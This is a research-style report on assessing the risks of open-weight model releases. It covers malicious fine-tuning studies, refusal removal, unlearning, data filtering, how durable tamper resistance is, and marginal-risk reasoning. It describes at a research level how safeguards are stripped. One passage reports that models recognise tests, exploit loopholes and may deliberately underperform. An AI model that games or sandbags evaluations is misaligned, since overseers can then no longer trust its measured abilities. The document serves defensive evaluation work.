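The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model in biology, but rarely by much. Kimi K2 was comparable on tacit knowledge, and all three competing models were within the margin of error on the long-answer test. DeepSeek was slightly behind on ProtocolQA. The clear exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss was significantly ahead of the other open models even before the fine-tuning. In SecureBio's tests it was about three to five points ahead of DeepSeek with a browser.

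The comparison favoured gpt-oss because OpenAI had fine-tuned it but none of its rivals. The rivals probably also had capabilities that fine-tuning would have revealed, so gpt-oss's real lead was likely smaller than the measured one. The result also depended on when the comparison was made. OpenAI began with DeepSeek as its main comparison, added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 when they came out partway through the work, and then cited those two as evidence that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do.

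OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either area, even with OpenAI's best training methods. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release the model, but that the study was not meant to determine the level of risk by itself. OpenAI also considers how misuse might happen and which safeguards are available. Wallace and colleagues no longer mention the decision in the abstract of the 2026 conference version, and say only that the results led them to believe the net new harm was limited.

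Outside experts from METR and SecureBio, along with the researcher Daniel Kang, reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked most urgent. It created TroubleshootingBench to address a concern that models might already have seen the older test's answers. It declined to use a stronger method of choosing among several answers in every test because it expected limited gains.

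Fine-tuned gpt-oss was closer to High in biology than "did not reach High" might suggest. It roughly matched o3 in SecureBio's tests, though o3 was no longer OpenAI's most capable system in this area. Less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI had announced that it was treating a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

### What the gpt-oss study could not show

The study gives good evidence of what a skilled team could do with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, but it cannot establish a permanent upper limit on what modified versions of the model can do.

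Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have underestimated the model. Their training data was small and incomplete. For example, it covered cryptography puzzles well but contained no real-world software flaws still unknown to defenders. Their agent software was simple, although other researchers had already got better results by splitting a task among several agents. They did not combine gpt-oss with other models or restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They also did no malicious fine-tuning for AI self-improvement, because they thought the model was far from High and unlikely to get there with a little more training.

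A stronger team, such as a state programme, might have more money, better data and more specialists than OpenAI assumed. The study also excludes groups that could build a comparable model from scratch. They need gpt-oss less, but might still use it to save time.

Spending more on a test can by itself change the result. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that models succeeded at more cybersecurity tasks when testers let them generate more text, and that earlier tests had allowed too little.

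Simulated attacks of this kind give a better lower bound than ordinary questioning on what misusers could extract. If testers get a model to do something dangerous, they have shown that it is possible, but if they fail, they have shown only that their own methods were not enough. Tse and colleagues are therefore too generous when they describe these attacks as giving a tighter upper bound. A developer has to add its own allowance for what stronger or later teams might achieve.

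### How hidden capability grows with model size

Few developers can repeat OpenAI's study, which needed an unusually good training system. A less demanding check is to remove a model's refusals without trying to teach it anything new. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, provides free software for this. It defines the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them.

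The software removes refusals in one of two ways. It can fine-tune the model on a small set of examples, or it can alter the weights to cancel the internal signal associated with refusing, which is the technique behind the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face. It then measures how many dangerous requests the model answers, and how accurately it answers harmless multiple-choice questions that draw on related knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the two results:

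effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × accuracy on related questions

A knowledgeable model that always refuses scores zero on this measure, as does a model that answers everything incorrectly. Suppose a small model and a large one each answer 4% of dangerous requests, with accuracies of 55% and 85%. Their scores are 0.02 and 0.03, so they look equally safe. If someone removes the refusals and both models answer 95% of the requests, the scores rise to 0.52 and 0.81. The gap between the scores before and after is about 0.50 for the small model and 0.77 for the large one.

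Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in Meta's Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. Accuracy on biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the refusals hardly changed it. The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the stripped versions answered up to 95%. The gap therefore widened with size, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models showed the same trend.

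The scores of the original Llama models stayed roughly flat as the models grew, apart from one 70-billion-parameter version that refused less often. A developer that tested only its release version could therefore train a much larger and more knowledgeable model and see no increase in danger. Tse and colleagues recommend estimating the gap before training starts, when the developer can still change the model's planned size.

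Removing refusals by fine-tuning typically reduced the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Removing them by cancelling the refusal signal caused almost no loss.

The measure is crude. It assumes that a model that does well on harmless questions would do equally well on dangerous ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues accept that this may overstate the danger. Each question has four answer choices, so a model that guessed would get about 25% right. The study also covered only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist retraining. The toolkit is most useful for measuring how much capability a model's refusals hide. A low score after removing those refusals does not show what the model could do if someone trained it for harm.

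### Weak elicitation and models that recognise tests

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Refusals are easy to spot. For example, gpt-oss scored zero on the long biology questions because it refused to answer, then beat the experts once it stopped refusing. Other failures look more like a lack of ability. A model that runs out of time or formats a command wrongly gets the same zero as one that can't do the task.

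One way to tell them apart is to increase the effort and see whether the score keeps rising. Wallace and colleagues did this in both parts of their study. In biology, they had the model answer each question many times and took its most common answer. This did not improve the results, which suggests that they had got what they could from that method. In cybersecurity, the share of challenges that the model solved at least once kept rising with more attempts, which suggests that a misuser willing to make many attempts would do better than the reported score.

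A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A score will understate a model's capabilities if the model performs worse when it recognises a test, and overstate them if it finds the answers online. OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions, and Wallace and colleagues saw no cheating with the browser in the cybersecurity tests, but they do not report checking for deliberate underperformance.

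Malicious fine-tuning may reduce underperformance, because it rewards the model for correct answers. But this works only for the kinds of task included in the training, and only if the testers can recognise a correct answer. Examining the model's internal states might also reveal abilities that do not show in its answers. Neither method is reliable enough for a developer to assume that a low score reflects the model's full ability.

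### From test scores to real harm

Even an accurate score measures only performance on a test, and most of these tests are harmless substitutes for steps in a dangerous process. Someone who wants to cause harm has to complete every step, which often requires physical work.

Two randomised trials with novices show how much results depend on the choice of task. Zhang describes one from March 2026, by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, which used written biosecurity tasks. Novices who could consult several leading models were about four times as accurate as those with only internet search.

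In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet alone on laboratory tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the people with models and 6.6% of those without. Those percentages represent about four and five people, so the difference means little.

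The models may still have helped somewhat. The group that used them did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, although this was not statistically significant either. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that the models made success less likely.

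The laboratory trial is a strong reason not to treat a high score on written questions as proof that a novice could do the work. It is weaker evidence that a new model is safe to publish. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect on completion, and developers have since surpassed the mid-2025 models it used. The trial also tested novices, whereas Zhang's graduate researcher already has laboratory training and might overcome the practical difficulties that stopped most participants.

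Cybersecurity tests measure something closer to real harm, because a model with the right tools can carry out an attack itself. But the simulated networks OpenAI used were simpler than those of real companies, so a high score does not prove that a model has reached High. Wallace and colleagues consider a low score more informative, because it strongly suggests that the model lacks skills an autonomous attacker would need. This holds only if the testers tried hard enough, and even many failed attempts can leave a good deal of doubt.

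### What 50 failures can establish

If a modified model fails all 50 test attempts at a dangerous task, its true success rate may still be above zero.

Call the chance of success on each attempt *p*, and assume that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the others. The chance that all 50 fail is (1 − *p*)^50. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this equal to 5%:

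(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

If all 50 attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 5.8% per attempt. If the true rate were higher, 50 failures in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

At a success rate of 5.8%, a misuser who makes another 50 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that all 50 fail is again 5%. The same holds whenever the misuser makes as many attempts as the testers did. If testers fail 1,000 times, they still cannot rule out a rate at which another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

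The 95% figure is the pessimistic end of what the evidence allows, and the true rate could be zero. If someone treated every possible rate as equally likely before the test, the 50 failures would lead them to put the chance of a success in the next 50 attempts at about 50%. Testers need to make far more attempts than the misuser they are worried about. To show with the same confidence that 50 attempts have at most a 5% chance of producing a success, they would need about 2,900 failures in a row.

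OpenAI ran 30 trials of each simulated network test and recorded no successes. Thirty independent failures leave an upper bound of 9.5% on the chance of success per attempt, so they do not show that a persistent attacker would fail.

### When retries are not independent

Attempts on the same task often fail for the same reason. If a model lacks a crucial fact, it may fail the thousandth attempt as surely as the first. Wallace and colleagues allowed for this when they estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. They used the formula

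chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

where α reflects how closely the attempts are related. If α is 1, they are independent. If it is lower, each extra attempt adds less. Their estimate was 367 attempts.

When attempts are related, retrying helps a misuser less, but the testers' failures are also less reassuring. If α were 0.5, 50 attempts would count as only about seven independent ones. Seven independent failures leave an upper bound of about 35% on the chance of success per attempt, far above the 5.8% that the testers would calculate by treating all 50 as independent.

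The calculation also stops being valid if a misuser changes the setup, for example with a new prompt, a better tool or more fine-tuning. Such changes can raise the success rate, and the earlier failures do not bound the new rate. Testers also cannot safely combine failures on different tasks, because 50 failures on a hard task do not show that the model would fail at an easier one.

No host can cap the number of attempts on a downloaded copy, so the person running it is limited only by how much each attempt costs and how hard it is to recognise a success.

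These limits vary widely between kinds of harm. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced group could make several hundred attempts to find flaws in open-source code, where it can work privately and check each result on its own machines. On a live system, needing that many attempts would probably deter anyone who wanted to stay hidden. In biology, a novice can cheaply ask a model the same question a thousand times, but may need weeks of laboratory work to tell which answer is right.

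Testers should therefore set the number of attempts separately for each profile and task. A 1% success rate is not reassuring for a task that a misuser can repeat cheaply and check in private, because 300 independent attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

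## Judging whether built-in safeguards will last

A safeguard can count in favour of publishing a model's weights only if it still works after someone downloads them, which rules out account checks, monitoring and external filters. Four kinds of safeguard are built into the weights and so remain after download: refusal training, removal of knowledge after training, tamper-resistant training, and filtering of the training data. Some take much more effort to undo than others.

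The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* also distinguishes defences inside the model from removable ones around it. It says removable safeguards still help to prevent accidents and hinder misuse by unsophisticated users. The institute's researchers rate two measures as especially important for open-weight models: curating the training data to reduce risk, and auditing with full access to the weights to measure it. They describe these ratings as best guesses.

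### Refusal training

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. In refusal training, which comes later, the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for declining such requests. The model learns when to decline, but its knowledge of the subject stays in the weights.

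Refusal training barely reduces ordinary performance, apart from causing some needless refusals, but it is easy to remove. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it, and that a misuser can get the model itself to write them. Larger models are no more resistant to this, as Dombrowski and colleagues found with Llama-3.

### Removing knowledge after training

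"Unlearning" methods try to remove the knowledge itself. Researchers often use one of these, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), for comparison. It changes the weights so that text on the unwanted topic produces meaningless internal signals, and tries to leave the signals for other text unchanged. Another method, circuit breaking, changes the signals that harmful text produces so that they no longer resemble the original ones.

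In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested circuit breaking on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The technique suppressed the model's answers to questions about hazardous biology with little loss of general ability. But the protection quickly failed when the team fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia text. Tse and colleagues cite similar work in which ten unrelated examples were enough to break leading unlearning methods.

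These results suggest that unlearning mostly hides knowledge. If the knowledge were gone, training on unrelated text could not bring it back. Someone who wants to misuse the model therefore doesn't have to teach it any biology, only to disrupt whatever is blocking the knowledge it already has.

### Tamper-resistant training

In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attacks while training the model and adjusts the weights to make those attacks less effective. The aim is to make removing a safeguard about as hard as retraining the model.

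Results so far fall well short of that. In a March 2026 survey of 16 open technical problems, Casper and colleagues report that inventors of such defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other teams attack, the best defences last for several hundred steps. The gap is partly a difference in units, because a step is one update of the weights and usually covers several examples. For instance, 300 steps of 16 examples each would use 4,800 examples. But Casper and colleagues also report that leading methods have consistently failed within dozens of steps, and that those which last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

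O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR, a prominent method of this kind, because they considered it expensive and delicate, and outside tests had found that it held up poorly against fine-tuning and made models less fluent. They instead tried a related method that disturbs the model's internal signals during training to provoke harmful answers, then trains against those answers. Adding it to circuit breaking in the 6.9-billion-parameter model helped against some hostile prompts, but fine-tuning on harmless data defeated the combination too.

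Casper and colleagues point out that designers usually train against a narrow class of attacks. Training against a wider range might give broader protection. But methods applied after pretraining may be unable to remove some kinds of knowledge deeply enough.

### Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes hazardous material before pretraining, so the model never learns it. Anyone who wants to misuse the model then has to teach it the missing subject, which should take more work than drawing out something it has already learned.

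To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, the team compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats and flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest version removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A gentler version used a second program to review the flagged documents in the final stage and removed only 5.0% of that stage's documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

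The team measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The original test was easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and built a second version that never shows the model the answers side by side.

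The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though circuit breaking lowered scores further. The team found no loss of general knowledge, reading comprehension or common sense.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. These models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as those with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text restored none of the knowledge. One attack that interfered directly with the models' internal signals raised their multiple-choice scores but not their scores on the other version of the test, so the researchers suspect that the models learned test-taking tricks.

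O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret the 17 hours as covering all four of the O'Brien team's fine-tuning runs, and estimate that one run cost about $50. If a single run took 17 hours, it would cost about $170 at the same hourly rate, which is still trivial.

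Getting the data may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble. The argument is reasonable, but the $200,000 overstates the obstacle because it includes the cost of test questions, which someone misusing the model would not need.

### When the user supplies the missing information

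A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, but models with circuit breaking failed to answer correctly, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. No combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

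O'Brien and colleagues point out that a misuser who can find the right document could also read it without a model, so the model may add little in such cases. The test was also unusually easy, because each abstract contained the answer. In a real project, someone has to know what to look for and how to combine what they find. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search the web better than novices, and suspect that the same applies to models, though they know of no direct test on large ones. If they are right, a filtered model with a search tool would still be less useful to a misuser than an unfiltered one.

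Teaching the models false information about biological threats gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone. It often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology text made them more familiar with the subject.

### Why effective filtering can still be cheap to undo

Later work filtered training data more precisely. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was far less effective, producing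 a model that matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. They were testing a common worry about filtering, that a model ignorant of a subject will not recognise which requests to refuse.

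These results show how little knowledge of the filtered material a model has at release, but not how hard it is to teach the model that material afterwards. Rathi and Radford report that filtering was ten times more robust to malicious fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method, but filtering may still offer little protection if the unlearning method offered very little.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured the amount directly, again using medicine. They also tried adding suppression to filtering, which meant that after every 50 steps of pretraining, they made one update that worsened the model's predictions on some of the filtered-out medical documents. The table gives their results for models with about 1 billion parameters. A method counts as undone when the model predicts medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

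| Method | Medical tokens needed to undo it | Multiple of document filtering | Added error on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20 | 0.59 |

Suppression made filtering about 20 times as durable and hardly affected the model's predictions of general text. The main drawback, shown in the last column, is some damage to biology, the neighbouring subject the researchers wanted to keep. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and Glarou and Jaggi stress that every method failed within their test budget.

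Document filtering failed after 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood attacks with 305 million. The two studies used different subjects, model sizes and definitions of success, and predicting medical text is easier to relearn than answering difficult questions. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the training settings that undid the protection fastest for each model. A developer therefore cannot apply either study's number to its own model.

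It is also unclear whether filtering becomes more durable as models grow. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, undoing suppression took more than five times as much retraining in the largest model as in the smallest, but plain document filtering became slightly easier to undo. All of these models are small by current standards; gpt-oss-120b, for example, is about 17 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

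Maiwald and colleagues did find that the cost rose with size in a different kind of model, the protein language model. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, and can predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and left viral proteins out of the training data. Performance on viral proteins fell, especially in the larger models, while performance on other proteins barely changed. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance, using at most about $80 of computing time for the largest model.

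The missing data was also much easier to get here, because the sequences came from a public database. Developers of biological models already use this kind of filtering. Evo 2's genetic training data, for example, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. For such models, filtering may stop someone who only downloads and runs the model, but it is weak protection against anyone who can fine-tune it.

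Some researchers are trying to confine dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the model during pretraining. The developer could then remove that part before publishing the weights and keep the complete version for trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues mention tests on language models with up to 5 billion parameters. Tse and colleagues consider this scale too small to show that the approach works at the frontier.

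### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best on precise knowledge found in a small share of the training documents. Much specialised biology is like this. A model is unlikely to infer from general text how a particular virus behaves in a particular animal, and a developer can remove the papers that report this behaviour without making the model worse at history or law.

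Filtering works less well on tendencies, such as toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests, because a model can pick them up from almost any training data. It can also fail on biology if too much biology data remains. OpenAI halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss with little measurable effect, possibly because the model learned much the same things from the other half. Casper and colleagues say developers publish too little about their filters to compare them precisely.

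Hacking relies heavily on skills that developers want their models to have. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find the bug and write a working fix has most of what it needs to find and exploit a flaw. Removing only hacking tutorials from the training data would leave those skills in place, while removing all the text that teaches them would ruin the model as a programming assistant. The gpt-oss study also suggests that hacking depends on general coding skill, since ordinary improvements in coding models would fix most of the weaknesses that limited that model's hacking.

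A user can also supply much of what a filtered model lacks by giving it the target's code or a hacking tool's documentation. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering works against offensive hacking. A developer that releases a model with reduced cyber ability should therefore measure how long the reduction lasts under retraining.

### How a durability test can mislead

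Testers often try too few kinds of modification. Most research on tampering has focused on fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues list many other ways to change a model, including deleting some of its weights, storing them less precisely, merging it with another model and training a new model on its outputs. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that two defences built to withstand fine-tuning failed against simpler methods that involve no training. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* would have looked stronger if the team had not supplied the missing abstracts.

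Testing on a small budget creates the same false confidence. If testers stop after 500 steps, they don't learn whether the safeguard would fail after more. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. A developer should therefore keep testing until the safeguard fails or the cost exceeds what the misusers it is worried about could pay.

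A test can also be tuned to the defence, deliberately or not. If the developer trained the model to withstand one kind of attack and then tests it with the same kind, the test will probably make the defence look stronger than it is. Training settings can also decide whether an attack works. The people who built the defence know which settings it handles well, so somebody else should choose the settings for the test.

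Scores measured before any tampering are a poor guide to a safeguard's durability. Glarou and Jaggi compared two ways of running suppression in a model with 113 million parameters. The first looked far stronger because it raised the model's error on medical text by 10.99, compared with 0.47 for the second. But most of the extra error disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and both versions took about the same amount of retraining to undo. The first also did far more damage to the model's performance on biology.

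### What a credible claim states

Reviewers can learn very little from the bare claim that a model's safeguards are tamper-resistant. They also need to know who the imagined misuser is, how much that person can spend, which modifications the testers tried, what they measured afterwards and who did the testing. The table gives these five details for the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which is better documented than most safeguards.

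| Element | What the study supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Someone who can fine-tune a model and already has a suitable collection of documents | How hard it would be to collect genuinely dangerous material |
| Budget | 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens | Larger budgets, which would cost little more in computing |
| Modifications | Hostile and harmless fine-tuning, interference with internal signals, supplied documents | Merging, training a new model on the outputs, and other methods |
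| Measured outcome | Accuracy on questions about biology related to weapons | Help with planning, laboratory work or long tasks |
| Tester | The team that built the filter | Whether an outside team would get the same result |

The claim would be that the filter kept the model's knowledge of this kind of biology low through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning by the filter's designers, but did not stop the model from using documents that a user supplied. This claim is narrower than "resistant to tampering", and a reviewer can check it.

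Few developers publish enough to fill in such a table. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with malicious fine-tuning before release. They warn that without shared tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that score well.

### How much credit to give

A developer should rely on a safeguard only as far as adversarial testing supports. For deliberate misuse, the developer should assume that an untested safeguard offers no protection. A tested safeguard should count as protection only against people who lack the resources testers needed to defeat it and can't get a modified copy from someone who has defeated it.

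Developers also need to avoid counting a safeguard twice. If a strong team has already fine-tuned the release version to estimate its worst-case capability, the score already reflects any protection that survived. Suppose a filtered model reaches 40% on a dangerous task after the team's best attempt to retrain it, and an unfiltered one reaches 70%. The developer should use the 40% and not reduce it further to account for the filtering.

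Giving a safeguard no credit without evidence that it will last may seem too strict. Most people who might misuse a model are not machine-learning engineers, and many will give up at the first obstacle. The UK AI Security Institute accepts that even removable safeguards hinder unsophisticated users. A safeguard that takes a month to break also gives defenders that time to prepare. And if untested safeguards get no credit, developers may see less reason to include them.

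These points are good reasons to include safeguards, but not to rely on them when deciding whether to release the weights. A safeguard reduces harm only until someone posts a copy with it removed, because other misusers then no longer have to overcome it themselves. Researchers also believed that their earlier defences had made misuse harder, but other teams broke many of those defences within dozens of steps.

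The objection is stronger where testers have shown that retraining is difficult or expensive and that modified copies are unlikely to spread. If retraining a filtered model required unpublished laboratory knowledge, few groups could do it, and those groups might keep the result to themselves. It would then be reasonable to credit the filter with stopping everyone else until a retrained copy appeared. But if the missing material is in a public database and retraining costs $80, as with the protein models, the filter deserves almost no credit for stopping anyone who can fine-tune a model.

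## Comparing the model with what is already available

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

Expected harm is roughly the number of people who attempt something harmful, multiplied by their chance of success and by the damage each success causes. A release can change all three, but uplift tests measure only the chance of success. If a model is cheap and convenient enough to attract people who would not otherwise have tried, releasing it can add risk even if it helps each of them no more than existing tools would.

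Nobody can observe what would happen without the release, so the developer has to describe it, including which other models people would use instead. Two teams can agree on everything about a model and still disagree about its marginal risk because they assume different alternatives.

The answer also depends on who is misusing the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the image of a ladder on which each person starts with some rungs in place. A model adds some of the missing rungs but not all of them.

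### Six steps

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) breaks the comparison into six steps, drawing on threat modeling in computer security. The table shows how the paper applies them to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Altered sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
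| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools for finding flaws | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist; one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images |
| 3. Describe existing defences | Layered protections, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Fine-tuned models let non-experts make images of a chosen person, and real victims exist |
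| 5. Ask how easily defenders could respond | Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws | Nobody can stop the models spreading, though action against specialised versions is feasible |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to good tools, and the balance with attackers does not shift sharply | People will go on misusing models already released |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use open models too. They judged it considerable for abusive images, because open image models gave abusers something new and victims had few ways to respond. A developer cannot recall the weights in either case, so irreversibility does not explain the difference.

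The first conclusion is now out of date. Epoch AI's running research summary, *Open-weight models*, describes a test from October 2026 in which Z.AI's GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working one-click exploits. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users. GLM-5.3 produced exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Researchers ran this test, so it does not show that criminals have done the same, but an assessor could no longer complete the fourth step as Kapoor and colleagues did in 2024. The assumption about the balance between attackers and defenders also needs rechecking.

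Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against their own steps for assessing risk and found six incomplete. They judged those six insufficient to show that open models increase the risk, but did not call them wrong. An incomplete analysis also cannot show that a release is safe. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools and models.

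The six steps do not produce a release decision. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the steps provide no way to weigh marginal risk against the benefits of openness or to count what people lose if the developer withholds the model. The steps also cover only harms that somebody has thought of.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose 100 people a year attempt a harmful task, and 2% succeed using only search engines, while 6% succeed using the best existing open model. A company's new model would raise the success rate to 7% if the company hosted it, allowing for occasional safeguard failures, or to 9% if it released the weights and people removed the refusals. A rival may publish an equally capable model in six months.

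| Baseline | Successes in the first year without the release | Successes the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines only | 2 | 7 |
| Existing open models | 6 | 3 |
| The new model, hosted with safeguards | 7 | 2 |
| Existing open models, then the rival's after six months | 7.5 | 1.5 |

All four figures in the last column are correct, and the company could choose whichever suited it. The figure that matters for the decision compares release with what would happen if the company kept the weights. If it would host the model, the baseline is the hosted version plus everything else people could use.

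Search engines are a useful baseline for measuring how much AI as a whole has added, but a poor one for a single release, because people already have better tools. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the accurate information language models can give about pandemic pathogens is also on the internet. This is a good response to worries about isolated facts, but it is less convincing when a model plans a project or finds the mistake in a failed experiment, because users of a search engine have to do that work themselves.

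A comparison with existing open models is fair only if the testers treat every model alike. They exaggerate what the release adds if they fine-tune only the new model, as OpenAI did in its study of gpt-oss, and understate it if they remove refusals only from the older models.

When a hosted model is the baseline, the worse a company's hosted safeguards are, the safer its open release looks. In the example, if the hosted version's safeguards failed completely, 9% of users would succeed with or without the weights, so the marginal risk of publishing them would be zero. Kapoor and colleagues are right that assessors should test hosted safeguards instead of assuming they work. But a host can repair its safeguards, so the baseline should be the protection it could reasonably achieve over the coming years, even if a jailbreak works today.

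### The Inkling assessment

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small on 30 July. Because neither model was at the frontier, the company mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

The company's own tests had three parts, and the results in all three were in line with those of other open-weight models. The first part covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks, and measured what the models knew and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered misuse more broadly, including harmful requests to models with access to tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, using text, images and audio in 17 languages.

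Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules for the model. Handshake AI tested conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when someone was testing it.

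Based on these tests and its study of versions fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

The scores in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) make that conclusion plausible. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Inkling scored 63.8% and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, Inkling scored 77.6% and three other open-weight models scored 80% or more. But these benchmarks test ordinary ability. The card gives no scores for the dangerous tasks, so readers cannot compare Inkling with other models on those.

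According to Thinking Machines, a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient". The company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility could make existing harmful capabilities easier to use.

A release can put an existing level of ability within reach of more people without beating the highest existing score. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling-Small scores 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly above the larger Inkling model. The compressed version of Inkling-Small runs on one high-end processor, while compressed Inkling needs at least four of the same kind.

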